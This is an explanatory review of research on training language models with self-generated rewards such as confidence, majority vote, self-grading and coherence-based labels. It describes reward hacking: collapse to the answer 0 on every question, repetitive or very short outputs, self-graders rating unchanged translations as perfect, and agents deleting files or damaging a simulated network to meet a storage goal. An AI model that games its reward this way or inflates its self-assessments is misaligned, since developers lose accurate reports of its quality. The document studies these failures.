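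By the fifth round, models trained on synthetic text had higher perplexity on held-out human text than matching models trained on human text, by a factor of 2.13 for Pythia and 1.46 for Gemma. Pythia's perplexity also rose when it trained on human text, from 23.2 to about 30. Comparing the synthetic chain with the original Pythia model would therefore give a larger factor, about 2.75, that includes the effect of further training.

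The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts. A dictionary built for the original model described the later models, trained on synthetic text, less and less accurately. In Gemma, the drop in accuracy was small in an early layer and largest in a late one. Updating the dictionary restored most of its accuracy, but in Pythia, information that a few features had captured was now spread over many.

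Gupte and colleagues' results matter for tracking bias through a model's internal features, although they did not measure social bias and trained each chain only once. Suppose a developer finds a feature in the first model that responds to a stereotype and monitors it in later models. A weaker response could mean that the bias has shrunk, or that the later models represent the stereotype differently. The developer would need to check the models' behaviour in each round to tell which had happened.

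## What happens when a model's own confidence or verdict becomes its reward?

Rewarding a model for its confidence, or for agreement among its answers, often makes it more accurate at first, and these early gains can match those from rewarding correct answers. In most of the longer experiments, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Much of the early gain comes from the model giving its most common answers more consistently. The worst failures come from shortcuts that earn the reward on every question, such as always giving the same answer.

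### From correct answers to self-made rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the three right ones earn 1 each while the five wrong ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.375, so training pushes each right answer up in proportion to 0.625 and each wrong one down in proportion to 0.375. If all eight earn the same reward, training doesn't push any of them up or down.

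In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers usually compute the reward for mathematics and programming by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running the code. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that need neither and tests five of them in detail.

| Reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Probability | A high product of the answer's token probabilities |
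| Average log-probability | Low perplexity |
| Low entropy | Next-token probabilities concentrated on a few tokens |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform |
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most of the model's other attempts |

One reward based on the model's confidence is the likelihood of its answer. Another is the negative logarithm of the answer's perplexity, which ranks answers as a low-perplexity filter would. Unlike a filter, which can only choose among existing pages, reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so training can produce text that scores better than anything on the web.

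Voting requires a short final answer to compare, which an essay or a translation doesn't have. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models for such open-ended tasks. The model writes several responses to an instruction, grades them, and trains on the best ones or on pairs ranked by grade.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model's probability towards answers to which it gives a higher reward. How much this helps depends on how often the model's favoured answer is right.

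Suppose a model faces ten questions. On seven, it gives the right answer 75% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%. If training sharpens the model completely, it always gives its most common answer to each question, so accuracy rises to 70%. But it can then never answer the other three questions correctly, however many attempts it makes. Before training, ten attempts at one of those questions had about a 94% chance of including the right answer at least once.

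He and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the majority vote. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, with a strength $\beta$. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the best the model can do under the reward and the penalty is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 4, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 86% after one full update and 96% after two, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates move only part of the way, but the model still converges to the initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority and every update raises its probability. The proof treats each question separately.

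They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of the 25, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### When is judging easier than answering?

Self-made rewards can help if a model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* gives a computational reason for this gap. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer may require searching a huge number of possibilities.

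Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses among ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the most probable token at each step leads to A and misses the most probable complete answer. Training can teach the model to start with B.

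Some tasks are also easy to check. In a Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 81 from 3, 6 and 25 takes some trial and error, but checking 3 × 25 + 6 takes a moment. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models judged their own Countdown solutions, and the verdicts served as rewards. These rewards worked much better than rewards based on average log-probability. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit its own checking mistakes, but their accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts.

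For other tasks, checking takes the same knowledge as answering. A model that hasn't learned the year of a battle can't check its answer, and one that misreads a Yoruba sentence will probably rate its own mistranslation as correct. Confidence is also different from checking, and in the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues it poorly predicted which answers were correct.

### How each reward fails

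He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the majority vote as the reward. At first, its scores on three competition tests matched or exceeded those of a model rewarded for correct answers. Then the votes became more unanimous while accuracy fell. They use "collapse" to mean this loss of accuracy while the reward rises, whereas "model collapse" usually means the loss of rare content.

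Nearly all of the many settings tried for each of the five rewards eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the problems. The rewards failed in three ways.

- Probability led to very short answers, since every further token lowers the product. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a careful solution of 100 tokens at 0.98 each gives only 0.13.
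- Average log-probability and low entropy led to repetition. Both are averages, so a model can improve them by adding text that is easy to predict. Repetitive web pages get past perplexity filters for the same reason.
- Self-certainty and the majority vote declined slowly and did not collapse during the first pass over the problems.

The slow decline of self-certainty may be specific to this set-up. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried the same reward with several Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science, and performance collapsed in every case.

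How long a model can train before it collapses depends heavily on what it has already learned. In the experiments by He and colleagues, rewards from the majority vote became almost entirely wrong within 40 steps for one Llama model and within 200 for a Qwen model. A related Qwen model, fine-tuned on worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. The experiments don't establish their claim that collapse is inevitable, because the fine-tuned model might have collapsed later or not at all.

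Across seven models, those that trained longer on majority-vote rewards before collapsing also tended to gain more from training with correct answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest a short majority-vote run as a test of a model that takes little compute. The test as they ran it required correct answers, although they say it needs none, because they define the moment of collapse by comparing the votes' rewards with the true ones.

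Small sets of problems were an exception. The model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that the model memorizes the few answers without otherwise changing much, and its probabilities did drift less than with larger sets. The reward may also help, because once all the attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward and training on that problem stops.

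### A model that answered 0

In a more extreme case, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority vote as the reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question.

One question was how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its answer. On another question, about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. The model could still reason about these questions, but the reward depended only on the final answer, and each attempt earned the full reward because all the attempts agreed.

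The sharpening proof does not predict this. It assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same, and 0 was almost certainly not the most common answer at the start to a question about grams of sugar. Because every question trains the same weights, a habit that produces agreement on some questions can spread to the rest. The habit is also hard to undo, because once every attempt gives 0, all attempts earn the same reward and nothing pushes the model towards 68.4.

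Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned of this possibility ten months earlier in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Their alternative reward, CoVo, also depends on the reasoning. At each step of a solution, a program compares the probability the model assigns to that solution's final answer with the probabilities it assigns to the other answers it gave to the same question. The reward is higher for solutions whose steps consistently favour their own answer, and for those that settle on it early. Trained with this reward, a small Llama model scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% when trained with correct answers.

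CoVo would probably penalise the first few solutions that derived 68.4 and answered 0, because their steps would favour 68.4. But it compares only answers that the model gave, so if every attempt ended in 0, there would be no other answer to compare. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the attempts varied, which may prevent them from all ending in the same answer.

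Preparation before reinforcement learning also made a difference. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved steadily with the majority vote as its reward, while a standard Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters got worse. The base version of that Llama model also improved after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on 43,500 worked solutions. The same preparation without the written-out reasoning did not work.

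### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote can correct questions on which the majority was wrong, so it does more than sharpen the model's existing answers to each question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 hard problems that were not part of the training. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

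The proposed explanation is that each training step combines updates from hundreds of questions. A question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a single wrong vote has little effect. The overall result depends on whether the wrong votes shift the model in a common direction.

Suppose a batch has 100 questions. On 70, the vote is right, and each of these pushes the model one unit north. The other 30 each push it one unit in some unrelated direction. Unrelated pushes mostly cancel, and 30 of them add up to only about 5.5 units, so the model moves nearly due north. If all 30 pushed east, they would add up to 30 units and turn the model 23 degrees off course. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the unrelated errors would shift the direction by less than half a degree, while the shared error would still shift it by 23 degrees. In general,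 for $B$ pushes $v_i$ of typical length $s$,

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\rVert^2 = B\,s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\bar{\rho}\big)$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ measures how well the pushes line up on average. It is 0 for unrelated pushes and 1 for identical ones.

Wilson and colleagues measured the pushes in five Qwen and Llama models. In the model they trained, pushes from correct rewards shared a direction, but the errors of the majority vote were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. In all five models, the average update from the majority vote pointed the same way as the one from correct answers, within the margin of error. They then compared other rewards on one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, 1 means the same direction as the true update, 0 an unrelated direction, and a negative number a partly opposite one.

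| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more reversed by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Separately trained reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
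| Answer length alone | – | −0.42 |

(The value of 1.01 reflects sampling error.) The second and third rows are the strongest evidence for the explanation, because random errors in the rewards leave the direction unchanged, while the same number of errors that follow a rule ruin it. This fits an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who replaced the correct answers to some questions with the model's most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong, although Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong.

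The comparison covered only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers, so it left out the hardest ones, where every attempt is wrong. On those questions, rewards based on the correct answer are all zero and have no effect, but rewards based on the majority vote may still reinforce the most common mistake.

Despite similar updates, rewarding correct answers produced a better model than rewarding agreement with the majority vote. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on a standard mathematics test had risen by 26.2 points with correct answers and by 23.7 points with the vote. When the most common of 64 answers was scored, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct answers but only to 77.2% with the vote. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from more consistent answers, as sharpening predicts. The errors also built up over successive steps slightly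 faster than unrelated errors would.

Twenty steps are far too few to rule out the collapses that He and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. Both findings can hold if errors are specific to each question at first and a shared error appears later. Answering 0 is a shared error because it pushes the model in the same direction on every question. A judge that marks down all writing in a dialect would also make a shared error, which a larger batch would not cancel.

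### When a model grades its own revisions

Self-assigned grades can go wrong even if the model's weights never change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian into English. Each model listed the errors in its translation, graded it from −25 to 0, and revised it, for up to ten rounds. It kept a revision only if it graded the revision higher than the previous version.

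The researchers measured self-bias as the model's grade minus a grade based on a human translation. For the Yoruba sentences, a graduate student also graded 50 translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in quality. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as four rats that "have developed diabetes". Both errors remained after two revisions. The human grade stayed at −11, but GPT-4's own grade rose from −11 to 0, the score for a perfect translation.

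The rule for keeping revisions explains part of the growth. It lets the model's own grade rise but never fall, so any rise widens the gap if the real quality stays the same. This would happen even if the grader's errors were random rather than caused by self-preference.

A related effect arises when a model picks the best of several attempts, as in the method of Yuan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues had three open models translate each Yoruba sentence up to 32 times and choose the version they graded highest. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, self-bias rose from 8.8 with a single translation to 20.9 with the best of 32. Choosing by grade favours translations that the model has overrated. For example, if 32 translations are equally good and their grades have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest grade will be about 6 points too high on average. The researchers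 did not then train the models on the chosen translations, so the experiment does not show how this bias in the training data would affect the next model.

Outside feedback worked better. A separate program with access to the human translation gave each model the location, type and severity of its errors, but not the corrections. The translations improved from round to round. In the example with the mice, GPT-4's second revision got a human grade of −1. The models could therefore correct many of their mistakes once something else had found them. However, this feedback was unusually good because the program had access to the right translation, and a developer who had such translations could train on them directly.

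### Labels that predict one another

A model can also produce labels for a whole dataset at once. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues look for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent, a method they call internal coherence maximization. The task might be to mark claims as true or false. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

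$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) - I(D)$$

The first term, mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from all the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "correct", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Without the second term, the highest-scoring labels would often be useless. Suppose there are 100 claims in 50 contradictory pairs. If the labels follow the truth and the model predicts each with a probability of 0.9, the first term is −10.5 (with $\alpha = 1$). Random labels, each predicted with a probability of 0.5, give −69.3. But if every claim is labeled "true", the model soon predicts "true" with a probability of 0.99, and the first term is −1.0, the highest of the three. This is the same shortcut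 as answering 0 to every question. The second term rules it out, because the 50 contradictions lower the score to −51.0.

The search starts from a few labels and changes them one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. A version for large datasets works in rounds. The model labels everything, a program removes contradictions by keeping the more probable labels, and the data is split into parts. For each part, a copy of the model trains on all the other parts and then relabels the part left out, so no copy relabels an example whose old label it has just learned.

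Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues summarise the results in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On several datasets, models trained on these labels were about as accurate on test questions as models trained on the correct labels. The model's labels can also lead to better results than human ones. They did so when the task was to guess an author's gender from a piece of writing, which people got right only about 60% of the time.

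Anthropic reports a larger test in which researchers used the labels to train a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku, then used that reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model scored higher than its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rated the new assistant above one trained with human supervision. This comparison is weaker evidence because one Claude model supplied the labels and another judged the results, and the two may favor similar kinds of answers.

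The method fails when the concept the developer wants does not stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues tested this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and the resulting labels were no better than chance. Any model can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that it matters, and other ways of sorting them are more coherent to the model. A few examples labelled by people could have conveyed the rule. A widespread misconception could cause a similar problem, because labels that follow it might predict one another as well as labels that follow the truth.

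### Does the signal have to come from outside?

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has no internal way to tell good training data from bad. They say the test that decides which data to keep must lie outside the model, depend on the real consequences of its actions, and be hard to manipulate. They also reject using a second model as the judge, because the two models may settle into rewarding each other's mistakes.

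In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters wrote programs to free storage space on simulated computer networks. Only attempts that freed space went into the training data for the next version. The experiment had three lines of 13 versions each, which differed in which earlier data they kept.

| Training data, from the sixth version on | Space freed by first version | Best later version | Last version |
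|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| The three latest rounds | 3.4% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| The three best earlier rounds | 4.3% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

All three lines improved, but the third then lost most of its gain, even though its signal always came from outside the model. An external signal is therefore not enough to keep training stable. The experiment also can't show that an external signal is necessary, because no line trained on data the model had judged itself. The reward can still be exploited, although Dodgson and colleagues say the set-up makes this impossible. A program can free space by deleting useful files, and the models sometimes damaged the simulated network so badly that the researchers had to replace it.

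Other results contradict the strong form of the argument. Without an outside judge to supply the reward, models improved by checking their own Countdown solutions, by voting, and by training on labels they had chosen for coherence.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence works. It treats the pretrained model as a summary of the text it learned from, and selects the set of answers most probable under that summary. On this view, choosing coherent answers involves no supervision by itself, but the whole process is partly supervised because pretraining supplied outside information. A self-made reward can help the model use that information better, but it can't add missing facts, such as who won an election held after pretraining.

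The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument, that developers need outside information to find errors shared by all of a model's judgments and to decide when to stop training. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so only a comparison with correct answers showed when accuracy had peaked. A modest set of reliable answers, kept out of training, might be enough, but it would have to include the kinds of questions and writing that the model is likely to misjudge.
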